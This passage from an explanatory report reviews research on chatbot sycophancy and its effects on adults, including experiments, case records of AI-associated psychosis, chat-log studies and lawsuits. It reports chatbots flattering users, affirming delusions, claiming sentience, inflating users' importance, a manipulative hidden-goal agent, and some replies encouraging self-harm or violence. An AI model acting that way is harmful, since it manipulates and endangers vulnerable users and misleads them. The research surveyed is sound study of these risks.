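Neither a warm tone nor the stated source changed the effect on people's judgment of the dispute. Participants trusted a reply more when told it came from a person, but it moved their judgment no further than the same reply attributed to an AI. Labelling a chatbot as a machine is therefore unlikely to protect its users from flattery.

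The main weakness of these experiments is the lack of a neutral chatbot. Cheng and colleagues found that people often read neutral replies as approval, so they compared approval with outright disapproval. The results therefore don't show how much of the gap came from approval making people more stubborn and how much from criticism making them more apologetic. Ibrahim and colleagues used a neutral chatbot in a separate experiment with 1,099 people. After one conversation, the sycophantic version had not made participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Neither outcome measures willingness to apologise, but the result suggests that criticism accounted for part of the difference in the *Science* paper.

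### Comfort without endorsement

Cheng and colleagues told both of their live chatbots to be empathic and to acknowledge the user's feelings where appropriate. The harm they measured therefore came from the chatbot's approval of what people had done, which a chatbot can withhold while still being kind.

If a woman dreads visiting her dying father and gets drunk before each visit, a chatbot can truthfully tell her that her dread is understandable, which may be a relief to hear, without telling her that drinking is a sensible way to cope. Likewise, if a man is frightened because he falsely believes his neighbours are listening through the walls, a chatbot can acknowledge his fear without agreeing that anyone is listening. Agreeing would be especially risky if the belief were a delusion, because it could reinforce the delusion.

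Chatbots' validation of users' feelings is worth keeping. In a survey of 228 adults by Ibrahim and colleagues, people wanted understanding and recognition of their strengths much more from someone close to them than from an AI. In a second experiment, with 391 adults, a sycophantic chatbot was better than a neutral one at providing both. This may comfort someone who has nobody to talk to late at night. Jain and colleagues warn that eliminating sycophancy could remove empathy that users value. They also point out that much of therapy's value comes from exposing people to other perspectives, which a chatbot that only comforts does not do.

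### Whether friends are any different

Friends also take our side, so a chatbot's agreement may not be a new kind of influence. The *Science* paper doesn't show whether chatbots agree with people more than friends do, because its human comparison data came largely from Reddit, where people expect an argument. Cheng and colleagues report the same result when they compared chatbots with paid online workers, but those workers were also strangers.

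Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, made a fairer comparison by giving human and AI advisers the same task. Participants decided how to divide a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Before deciding, some discussed the choice in a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5 and others with another participant. The chatbot affirmed what the person wanted to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. Both rarely disagreed openly (3% or less), so the human advisers differed from the chatbot mostly by not taking a position.

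The chatbot also adapted its advice to the person it was talking to. When the researchers asked the model how to divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 trials. In conversation with participants, it suggested an average of £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. Participants who felt that their adviser agreed with them tended to rate it as less manipulative, whether it was a person or a chatbot.

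The advice did not measurably change how much people gave. Donations averaged £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, differences small enough to be due to chance. People have little reason to change their plans when an adviser mostly endorses what they already intend to do.

These advisers were strangers too, and only 64% of the people they advised believed they were talking to a human. Friends probably agree more often than strangers do, but none of the experiments measured this. A single flattering reply from a friend may be as harmful as one from a chatbot, since the stated source made no difference to people's judgment in the *Science* experiments. But a friend of the man in the Christmas dispute might know his sister-in-law and hear her version, or get tired of his complaints. The man might also have another friend who disagrees.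 The chatbot has only his account, and he can use it whenever he wants to hear that he was right.

### Political opinions, self-image and everyday choices

In three experiments with 3,285 people, Steve Rathje and colleagues tested the effects of chatbots agreeing with users on divisive political issues (*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, 2025). *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the design. In the first experiment, 1,083 US adults talked with GPT-4o. Three groups discussed gun control, one with a version that had no special instructions, one with a version told to validate their view, and one with a version told to question it. A control group talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment, with 1,019 participants, used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and healthcare.

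The validating chatbots made people's opinions more extreme and more certain, and the questioning ones had the opposite effect. People who talked to a validating chatbot also rated themselves further above average on desirable traits. They tended to see the chatbot as unbiased, while people who talked to a questioning one tended to see it as highly biased.

In the third experiment, 1,183 people talked with GPT-5, Claude or Gemini, and the researchers tested the effects of validation and one-sided facts separately. One-sided facts were the main reason people's opinions became more extreme and certain, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. This fits Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that facts persuade better than other methods. A chatbot that sympathises with an angry voter may harden his opinion less than one that calmly gives him only the evidence on his side.

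Two later papers limit what one can conclude from these experiments. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that the standard models, which were not instructed to flatter, had no effect on political attitudes. The effect on self-image may not be robust. In a three-week trial, Ibrahim and colleagues found that a sycophantic chatbot did no more than a neutral one to raise people's ratings of themselves against the average person.

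Conlon and Schwardmann's own experiment suggests that ordinary sycophancy can leave people better informed. Each of 1,500 participants made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot before deciding. The standard chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it. Yet after talking to it, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together than those who had no chat, by a modest 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers who predicted the outcome, 82.3% expected the chatbot to push people apart. A version instructed to be more sycophantic brought people together less, but did not push them apart.

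Conlon and Schwardmann think people take useful information from the chatbot and discount the flattery. In line with this, choices moved closer together when the chatbot stated more facts or gave a larger share of opposing arguments. The explanation works better for investments than for family quarrels, because a chatbot may have a lot of information about investing that the user lacks, but its information about the user's brother all comes from the user.

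### Weeks of agreement

Most of these experiments lasted a single session. In early 2026, Ibrahim and colleagues ran a three-week trial in which they assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot were to have 12 conversations about personal matters. The researchers chose topics where approval could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

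By the end, people with the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask close friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives, scoring 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 for the neutral group. They did not spend less time with other people, but they seem to have judged those relationships by a different standard. The neutral group felt more understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group the gap was only 0.13 points, and this narrower gap statistically accounted for about 41% of the difference in satisfaction between the groups.

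The sycophantic chatbot made people feel better immediately after each conversation, but it did not make them feel more understood by others or more willing to admit they might be wrong. Another experiment, with 592 adults, suggests how such a chatbot could slowly displace friends. After one sycophantic conversation, people expected that making a friend, partner or relative understand the same problem would take more effort, and felt less need to discuss it further. These effects are small, and nobody knows whether they grow or level off over months. The chatbots in the trial had no memory of earlier conversations, unlike many commercial products.

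People who act on a chatbot's personal advice may not feel any better later. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, had 2,302 UK adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. They discussed either a problem with their health, career or relationships or, in the control group, their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. Among people with the most serious problems, 62% said they had followed it. Giving the chatbot personal information about the user raised the rate from 73.6% to 77.7%.

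People who had discussed a problem had slightly lower well-being immediately after the conversation than those who had discussed hobbies, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. People who followed the advice about their problem reported greater improvements in well-being, but so did people who followed advice about hobbies. This may be because people who act on advice are more motivated to begin with. Because the control group also talked to a chatbot, the trial did not test whether talking to one is better than not talking to one.

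The trial also cannot show what happens when people follow bad advice, because Luettgau and colleagues filtered out potentially harmful replies, which would otherwise have reached 22 of the 2,302 participants. Sycophancy as a whole did not predict whether people followed the advice, but in an exploratory analysis, people whose chatbot had flattered them more were more likely to say they had followed it.

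## Which adults are more easily influenced

Average effects can hide large differences between people. If a chatbot moves opinion by 10 points on average, it may move everyone by 10, or move half of people by 20 and the rest not at all. Researchers can distinguish these cases with an interaction test, which checks whether the chatbot's effect, measured against a comparison group, is larger for some people than for others. Most of the evidence about who is susceptible is weaker, consisting of correlations or clinicians' impressions.

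In the Gemini experiments, Akbulut and colleagues tested 3,590 people in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India, and found significant differences in 22 of 24 comparisons between India and the other two countries. On health and policy, Indian participants were more likely to commit themselves to an action or give up money, but less likely to strengthen their original view. These comparisons combined people who talked to Gemini with people who only read cards, so the differences may not be due to the chatbot. The policies and the sums of money also differed between countries. The results are a good reason to test chatbots in each country separately, but they don't show that people in one country are more susceptible than people in another.

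### Personality and self-esteem

The experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* did test whether participants' traits changed the effect of a chatbot's approval. The preprint reports that none of the measured traits did. These were age, gender, race, attitudes to AI, knowledge and use of AI, and the "Big Five" personality traits, such as agreeableness. It concludes that anyone can be susceptible.

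However, 800 people is a small sample for this question. In the live chats, the 95% confidence interval for approval's effect on people's belief that they were right ran from 0.81 to 1.26 points. Comparing the effect between two halves of the sample doubles the margin of error. A rough calculation from that interval suggests that the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.65 points between the halves. Approval could therefore have raised this belief by 1.35 points in one half and 0.7 in the other, and the test might well have missed the difference. For willingness to make amends, the smallest reliably detectable difference (about 0.75 points) is larger than the average effect (about 0.5), so the test could have missed a group that approval hardly affected.

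In the hidden-goal experiment, Sabour and colleagues found only weak links between personality and susceptibility to influence. Among people making purchase decisions, those with lower self-esteem moved to a harmful option more often (P = 0.03, meaning that chance alone would produce a link at least this strong about 3% of the time). Unemployed people and those who trusted AI more also tended to do so, but these links were not statistically significant (P = 0.08 and P = 0.09). In the emotional scenarios, people with a stronger sense of social obligation made better choices (P = 0.008). These are correlations in a sample of 233 people, divided between two topics and three chatbots. Because the experiment examined several traits, one or two of these results could easily be due to chance.

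### Prior belief, age and knowledge of AI

People's existing beliefs seem to affect the direction of a chatbot's influence more than its size. In the finance part of the Gemini experiments, the share of people who disagreed with the manipulative chatbot and then changed their minds was 30 percentage points higher than with the cards. Among people who agreed or were neutral, the share whose view strengthened was 32 points higher. These figures measure different outcomes, though, and Akbulut and colleagues did not test one against the other.

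Confidence in the belief may matter more. Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, studied 56 students aged 19 to 28 and 74 adults aged 65 to 83. Participants judged two dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five from a runaway trolley, in one case by pulling a switch and in the other by pushing a man off a footbridge. They then read a reasoned argument from ChatGPT against their answer. About a third reversed their judgment (32% for the switch and 37% for the footbridge). Those who had been less confident or had found the question harder were more likely to change their answer.

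Psychologists had reasons to expect older adults to be either more or less easily influenced than younger ones. Older adults tend to save mental effort, which might lead them to ignore a counterargument, but they also rely more on outside aids such as reminders, which might lead them to accept one. In this experiment, older adults changed their ratings more than younger ones on the switch dilemma. They also tended to reverse their judgment more often, but that difference was not clear-cut. On the footbridge dilemma, older adults with lower scores on cognitive tests were more likely to side with the chatbot, which suggests that cognitive ability may matter more than age.

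The experiment had no comparison group that answered twice without the chatbot, so some people may have changed their minds anyway. The researchers estimated that it could reliably detect only odds ratios of about 3.45 or more, for example if 50% of one group reversed and 78% of another did. Because neither dilemma has a correct answer, a reversal is not a harm, and someone who is unsure probably ought to be more open to a good argument.

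Knowing about AI appears to offer little protection. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested an exercise in which people play the part of a language model in training. The exercise raised participants' ratings of their own AI literacy and made them harder to persuade. But neither those ratings (regression coefficient −0.04, where 0 means no relationship; P = 0.72) nor trust in AI (0.04; P = 0.62) predicted how far an AI persuaded them. Tamura and colleagues likewise found that neither trust in AI nor experience with chatbots predicted who reversed their judgment. One explanation is that people judge their own AI literacy poorly, in which case a test of their knowledge might give a different result.

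Little direct evidence supports or contradicts the common assumption that educated people are less easily influenced by chatbots. Cheng and colleagues do not list education among the traits they recorded, and all of the younger adults in the trolley experiment were students.

### Loneliness, attachment and heavy use

Research on loneliness mostly measures well-being and dependence, not how easily a chatbot changes someone's mind. For *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 US adults who use Character.AI, a platform for talking to invented characters. People who used it mainly for companionship reported lower well-being than other users (coefficient −0.48). The gap was wider among those who used it intensively or confided in it a great deal. Confiding in other people is usually associated with higher well-being, according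 to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*.

People with fewer close contacts were more likely to use Character.AI mainly for companionship, but the link was weak. Single people were slightly less likely than others to use it this way. Network size, age, gender, relationship status and length of use together explained about 3% of the variation in whether people used it mainly for companionship. Users' stated purpose is a poor guide to how they use the chatbot, since only 11.8% chose companionship as their main reason but 51% described their chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner".

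The lower well-being of companion chatbot users does not show that the companionship is bad for them. The causation may be reversed: lonely people may be more likely to look for a chatbot to talk to, which would produce the same correlation even if the chatbot had no effect or helped a little. An event such as a divorce could also cause both the loneliness and the chatbot use.

Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed adults in four countries four times over 12 months for *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026). Repeated surveys of the same people can show whether isolation or chatbot use tends to change first. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that 2,149 people completed at least one survey and that 26% to 30% used chatbots socially at any one time. People who felt more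 isolated tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later. Those who increased their use then tended to feel more isolated at the next survey.

The evidence that loneliness leads to chatbot use is stronger than the evidence that chatbot use leads to loneliness. Folk and Dunn found the first link on both a single question about emotional isolation and a broader measure of social connection, but found the second only on the single question. They describe their analyses as exploratory.

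They also found that major life events, including breakups, were not followed by more social use of chatbots. Yet the 18 companion users in Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* often said they had turned to a companion when they were lonely, grieving or ending a relationship. The two findings are compatible because we can't learn from interviews with users how many people go through a breakup and never open a companion app.

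Randomised trials, which avoid reverse causation, have not found that short, regular sessions with companion chatbots make people lonelier. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), 183 people spent ten minutes a day for 21 days either talking to a companion chatbot or playing word games. The chatbot had no significant overall effect on their social health or relationships. In experiments described in Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, some using a chatbot built on GPT-3, AI companions eased loneliness as much as contact with a person did. Neither result is strong evidence about people who choose to spend hours a day with a companion.

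A four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab comes closer to ordinary use. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 adults to text or voice versions of ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, and to different kinds of conversation. Participants who used the chatbot more each day ended the trial lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and they socialised less with other people. Participants chose how much to use it beyond the daily task, so this is again a correlation, and lonelier people may have talked to it more.

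In exploratory analyses, people with a stronger tendency to become emotionally attached ended up lonelier, and those who trusted the chatbot more became more dependent on it. Trust may affect whether people come to rely on a chatbot, even if it does not predict whether a single argument will persuade them. People may also come to trust a chatbot because they already depend on it.

Greater dependence does not always mean greater loneliness. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites a study that identified a group of "satisfied dependents", companion users who were less lonely than others but had more problematic use. It also describes users of Replika, a companion app, who felt intense loss when the company changed or ended the relationship. A loneliness questionnaire would probably miss such people until the product changed.

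### Distress and psychosis risk

Evidence about distress comes mainly from records of ordinary use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used automated tools to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where several of the researchers work. In about one conversation in 300, the user showed signs of severe vulnerability. When the user seemed vulnerable, the conversation was more often one that could distort their beliefs or lead them to hand over important decisions.

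This is a correlation, and the same automated analysis rated both the user's state and the danger in the conversation, so a dramatic transcript may have scored high on both. The correlation also conflicts with the UK AI Security Institute's trial of GPT-4o, in which people with the most serious problems were less likely than others to say they had followed the chatbot's advice. Advice about serious problems may be harder to follow, so neither result shows whether distress makes people more suggestible.

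*Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026) is the most detailed survey of people at risk of psychosis. In July 2025, Buck and Maheux surveyed US adults aged 18 to 25 and used a screening questionnaire to divide them into low-risk and elevated-risk groups. The groups were equally likely to have tried generative AI but used it differently. The table covers the 846 respondents who had used generative AI.

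| Use or belief | Low risk | Elevated risk | Odds ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Used chatbots several times a day | 9.9% | 22.0% | 2.56 |
| Started six or more conversations a day | 9.5% | 18.0% | 2.10 |
| Typically used them for over 30 minutes at a time | 10.4% | 13.3% | 1.32* |
| Saw AI as a therapist | 22.0% | 46.5% | 3.08 |
| Saw AI as a friend | 28.9% | 50.6% | 2.52 |
| Saw AI as a romantic partner | 2.6% | 6.6% | 2.62 |
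| Believed AI could reveal that they were special or powerful | 8.8% | 28.2% | 4.09 |
| Believed AI gave them facts about people working to harm them | 3.1% | 17.0% | 6.32 |

*The 95% confidence interval includes 1, so chance could explain the difference.

The elevated-risk group returned to chatbots more often, but its sessions were not clearly longer. A safeguard that reacts only to very long sessions could therefore miss much of this group's heavy use.

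The survey shows greater exposure, but it does not show that chatbots influence these young adults more or cause their symptoms. People who already suspect that others are watching them will naturally ask a chatbot about it, and the survey did not record the chatbot's replies. Some of the association also arises because both questionnaires include questions about unusual beliefs. Scoring above the screening questionnaire's cut-off, as 28% of the sample did, is not a diagnosis.

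Psychiatric researchers Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that a user's existing vulnerabilities and pattern of use combine with a chatbot's sycophancy and false statements to encourage delusional thinking. In statistical terms this would be an interaction, meaning that the effect of the chatbot's behavior would depend on the user's vulnerabilities and pattern of use. They present this as a provisional hypothesis and do not test it.

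### Why a sceptical user can face more risk

A rough model of a person's yearly risk multiplies the three components of vulnerability: the number of conversations a year in which a chatbot gives them bad advice, the chance that they act on it, and the harm the mistake causes. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Invented user | Conversations with bad advice | Chance of acting on it | Cost of each mistake | Expected yearly loss |
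| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suggestible, occasional use | 4 | 30% | £200 | £240 |
| Sceptical, heavy use | 60 | 5% | £200 | £600 |
| Suggestible, asks once about a pension | 1 | 30% | £20,000 | £6,000 |

The sceptical user is one-sixth as likely as the first user to act on a given piece of bad advice, but she receives 15 times as much of it, so her expected loss is two and a half times as large. Her risk would be greater than the first user's at anything over 24 such conversations a year. The third user has only one conversation, but its stakes outweigh everything else.

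The model needs adjusting when every conversation concerns the same irreversible decision, such as selling a house, because the person can make that mistake only once. If each conversation has an independent chance *p* of succeeding, the chance that at least one of *n* conversations succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This is 76% for the first user and 95% for the sceptical heavy user, who is still at greater risk, but by a smaller margin.

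In reality the conversations would not be independent, since someone who has rejected an idea ten times may keep rejecting it or may eventually give in. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) found that chatbots adjusted to seek a relationship lost some of their initial appeal with repeated use, while those adjusted to avoid one became more appealing. By contrast, participants in Sabour and colleagues' emotional scenarios made slightly more harmful shifts as the session went on, though this trend was not statistically significant (P = 0.06). Neither result shows how influence changes over months of daily use.

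### Mental illness and ordinary vulnerability

In experiments, chatbots have also influenced adults with no known mental illness. Sabour and colleagues excluded people with current mental illness, and their manipulative agent still steered most purchase decisions to a harmful option. In Tamura and colleagues' experiment, no participants reported a history of psychiatric disorder, and about a third reversed a moral judgment.

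Safeguards only for high-risk users would miss many people. The low-risk group in the psychosis-risk survey was much larger than the high-risk group, so it included 54% of those who saw AI as a therapist and 44% of those who believed AI could reveal that they were special or powerful. The most severe outcomes may still fall mainly on people who were already ill, but patient records would be needed to check that.

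The opposite claim, that everyone is equally vulnerable, is no better supported. Cheng and colleagues conclude that anyone can be susceptible, but some people could still be twice as susceptible as others, and the experiments might not have detected the difference. Even if everyone were equally susceptible, some people would be more vulnerable because they use chatbots more often. Buck and Maheux found that young adults at elevated psychosis risk were about twice as likely as others to use chatbots several times a day.

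People in a suicidal crisis or a psychotic episode are missing from these experiments, so evidence about them has to come from medical records and individual cases.

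## Delusions and suicidal crises linked to chatbot use

Psychiatrists use the term AI-associated psychosis (usually "AI psychosis" in the press) for psychosis whose timing and content are linked to chatbot use. The term is not a formal diagnosis and does not imply that the chatbot caused the psychosis. It would fit, for example, a man who becomes convinced during weeks of nightly conversations with a chatbot that it has chosen him as a prophet.

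The psychiatrist John Torous and two co-authors proposed names in *The Lancet* for the roles a chatbot can play in such an illness, according to the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026). The chatbot is a catalyst if it sets off new symptoms, an amplifier if it worsens existing ones, and an object if the delusion is about it. It is a co-author, as the name suggests, if it and the user develop the delusion together. Without the chatbot, someone whose symptoms it set off might have stayed well, while someone for whom it was only the object might have become just as ill and had delusions about something else.

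### Cases in medical records

Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee noticed more patients arriving with delusions about AI and decided to count them. Zachary Bergson and colleagues published the results in *JAMA Psychiatry* in October 2026, and Psychiatric News summarised them in *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). Of the 215,712 patients who received mental health care at the center between December 2022 and April 2026, the researchers linked psychosis to chatbot use in 28, or about one in 7,700. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded use of it.

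Of the 28 patients with AI-associated psychosis, 61% were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 29% of those who only had delusions about AI. Age could explain some of this gap, since first episodes tend to come early in adult life, when people also use chatbots most. But an earlier version of the paper, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, included a third group of 17 patients with psychosis whose chatbot use seemed neutral. First episodes were significantly less common in that group than in the AI-associated group, so chatbot use alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

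The chatbot's most common role was to worsen existing symptoms (64%), followed by being the object of the delusion (21%). The other two categories included only four patients. Most patients were having a first episode, but psychosis often develops over weeks or months before anyone diagnoses it, so they could already have had symptoms for a chatbot to worsen. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that people at this stage are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them. A chatbot will offer answers at any hour. Three raters judged the chatbot's role from clinicians' notes, using a rating system that has not been clinically validated.

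Twenty-four of the 28 patients appeared after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for its sycophancy. About 57% of the study period came after the release, so an even spread would have put about 16 cases there. But far more people were using chatbots by then, which would produce more cases even if no model had become more sycophantic. Clinicians may also have begun to ask about chatbots once newspapers covered the subject. The link to GPT-4o is also inferred from dates, since only 15 of the 28 patients had records that matched the search term "ChatGPT". To separate the effect of sycophancy from that of growing use, researchers would need the number of cases per user of each model.

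A Danish team found a wider range of harms. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University Hospital, and two colleagues searched more than ten million clinical notes from nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients treated between September 2022 and June 2025. They looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty common misspellings, as Petrova (2026) describes in *AI and mental health*. The search found 126 patients, and the researchers judged that chatbot use had potentially harmful consequences for 38 of them. Delusions had worsened in 11 cases, six cases involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and in five cases patients with eating disorders used chatbots to fixate on calories. But 32 patients had used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, for example to understand their symptoms or for company.

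The number of harmful cases in the Danish notes rose over time. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard attributes part of the rise to greater awareness among staff, but believes the study found only "the tip of the iceberg".

Neither study gives a rate of harm among chatbot users. Both divide the number of cases by the number of psychiatric patients, many of whom may never have used a chatbot. Both also depend on what clinicians happened to write down, and the Danish doctors did not routinely ask about chatbots. If half of the Vanderbilt patients used chatbots and clinicians recorded one case in ten, the rate among users would be 0.26%, twenty times the published figure. It would be lower if some of the 28 patients would have become just as ill without a chatbot. Even a correct rate for psychiatric patients would not apply to the general public, and neither study includes people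 who became ill but never sought treatment.

### A first episode and a relapse

Clinical notes rarely record what the chatbot wrote, but *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) draws on a patient's chat logs as well as her medical history. She was a 26-year-old medical professional in California with no history of psychosis or mania. She had a firm understanding of how language models work, which is one more reason to doubt that such knowledge protects people.

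She had other risk factors, including a history of depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, for which she took an antidepressant and a prescription stimulant. When she started using GPT-4o, she was badly short of sleep after being on call. Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier, and she asked the chatbot whether he had left an AI version of himself for her to find. Over another sleepless night she gave it more details about him and encouraged it to use "magical realism energy".

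The chatbot warned her that it could never replace her brother and that a full download of his consciousness was not possible, but it also listed traces of him online and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were "emerging in real life". As she became more convinced, it wrote, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something." Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and believing that she could communicate with her brother and that ChatGPT was testing her.

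Her doctors withheld the stimulant, tapered the antidepressant and tried three antipsychotics in turn. The delusions disappeared on the third, and she went home after seven days. Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant and antidepressant. She resumed long conversations with ChatGPT, which by then ran on GPT-5, and found it "much harder to manipulate". Three months later, after losing sleep during air travel, she again believed that she was in contact with her brother, and that ChatGPT was taking over her phone. She returned to hospital, restarted the same antipsychotic and recovered within three days.

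The logs are good evidence that a chatbot encouraged a delusion while it was forming, but not that she would have stayed well without the chatbot, because sleep loss and stimulants can contribute to psychosis on their own. Her relapse after she resumed using the chatbot would have been strong evidence that it was a cause if nothing else had changed, but she had also stopped the antipsychotic, restarted the stimulant and lost sleep. Pierre and colleagues add that the second set of delusions arose largely without encouragement from ChatGPT.

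They suggest two warning signs for clinicians: immersion, in which a person talks to a chatbot in preference to other people, and deification, in which the person regards it as a superhuman intelligence. Another case report, *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describes a similar mix of causes. The clinicians did not consider the chatbot the main cause of the psychosis, but thought it had affected the patient's behaviour and engagement with treatment.

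### Inside the conversations

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 users. Some of the users had answered a call for people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation. The researchers excluded logs without signs of delusions. Of the chats, 81% were with GPT-4o and 12% were with GPT-5. One user died by suicide while exchanging messages with the chatbot.

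About half of the logs contained pseudoscientific theories, such as a way to travel faster than light, and about half contained discussions of whether AI is sentient. All 19 users treated the chatbot as a person. In all but one of the logs, the chatbot claimed to have feelings or otherwise presented itself as sentient.

The researchers developed a list of 28 features and used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to check every message for them. It found delusional thinking in 15.5% of the users' messages. It also found that 21.2% of the chatbots' messages claimed or suggested that the chatbot was sentient, and 37.5% claimed that the user or their ideas had grand significance. One chatbot told a user that an idea was the kind of thing that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP".

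The paper's figure for sycophancy is less informative. The paper gives it as more than 70% of chatbot messages in one place and more than 80% in another, and it includes messages that only summarised what the user had written. Therapists also summarise what people tell them, to show that they are listening. A summary becomes sycophantic when the chatbot adds that the user's thought will change the world, an addition that Moore and colleagues describe as common.

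Conversations continued for more than twice as long on average after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, and over 50% longer after the chatbot presented itself as sentient. Chatbots may prolong conversations by sending such messages, but a user who is already infatuated is also likely to keep typing whatever the chatbot replies.

The researchers manually checked every message Gemini flagged as suicidal or violent. The table shows how often each type of response followed the messages they confirmed. A chatbot could respond to the same message in more than one way.

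| Chatbot's response | After suicidal or self-harm thoughts (69 messages) | After violent thoughts (82 messages) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acknowledged the user's feelings | 66.2% | 59.6% |
| Discouraged the act | 56.4%* | 16.7% |
| Encouraged or facilitated it | 9.9% | 33.3%† |

*Includes pointing the user to outside help.
†Another passage in the paper gives 17%.

Talking about suicidal thoughts can help people, so acknowledging the feelings is not a fault. The encouragement is much more worrying, even though 9.9% of so few messages is only about seven. Many of the users went through repeated crises while talking to the chatbot, and Moore and colleagues infer that giving out a crisis line's number may not be effective for everyone. The sample can't show how many people are helped by being given the number, because those who got help and recovered had less reason to send in their logs.

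The study also had no comparison group. Some of these features, such as affection for the chatbot or talk of AI consciousness, may be nearly as common in the logs of heavy users who never became deluded. Moore and colleagues accept this and present their list as a description of what happened to these users, not as a way to detect delusions.

### OpenAI's weekly estimates

OpenAI can search far more conversations than any outside researcher. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, October 2025) estimates how many ChatGPT users show signs of a crisis in a given week.

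| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Per million weekly users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 700 |
| Explicit suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1,500 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1,500 |

One person can appear in more than one row, and the estimates do not separate adults from teenagers. The estimates are more than a year old. OpenAI warned at the time that they might change substantially as its methods improved, and that later measurements might not be comparable.

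When a condition is rare, even a very accurate detector can flag more people without it than with it. Suppose 100 of every million users are psychotic or manic, and a detector catches 90 of them but also wrongly flags 600 other people, or 0.06% of the rest. It would flag 690 people, or 0.07% of users, and 87% of those flags would be wrong. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch enough real cases. False positives also occurred in the chat-log study, where Gemini flagged 133 messages for violent thoughts and the researchers confirmed only 82. Detectors also miss people who hide their distress or express it indirectly, so the true figures could be higher or lower than OpenAI's.

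The estimates do not show whether ChatGPT made anyone worse, because some members of any large population are psychotic or suicidal in a given week, and many of them now use chatbots. The figures are more useful for estimating how many people a safeguard might need to reach. At OpenAI's rates, a service with ten million weekly users would have about 15,000 who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

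### Lawsuits about adult users

Early publicity about suicide and chatbots centred on two American teenagers, but adults and their families have also sued. In November 2025, two American legal groups, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI, most of them about adults. According to Moore and colleagues, the allegations include dependency, addiction, delusions and suicide. The groups accuse ChatGPT of emotional manipulation and of acting as a "suicide coach". The following month, 42 state attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers demanding safeguards against sycophantic and delusional output. Other deaths became public without a lawsuit, including that of Sophie Rottenberg, whose mother wrote about her daughter's conversations with ChatGPT.

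The lawsuits' claims are allegations and give only one side's account. Even a verdict would not settle the scientific question, because a claimant in an American civil case generally has to show only that the product more likely than not caused the harm, a weaker standard than most researchers would accept. A settlement would show even less, since companies often settle to avoid the cost of a trial. The cases could still produce useful evidence, because each side can demand documents from the other, potentially including complete chat logs.

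### The dispute over causation

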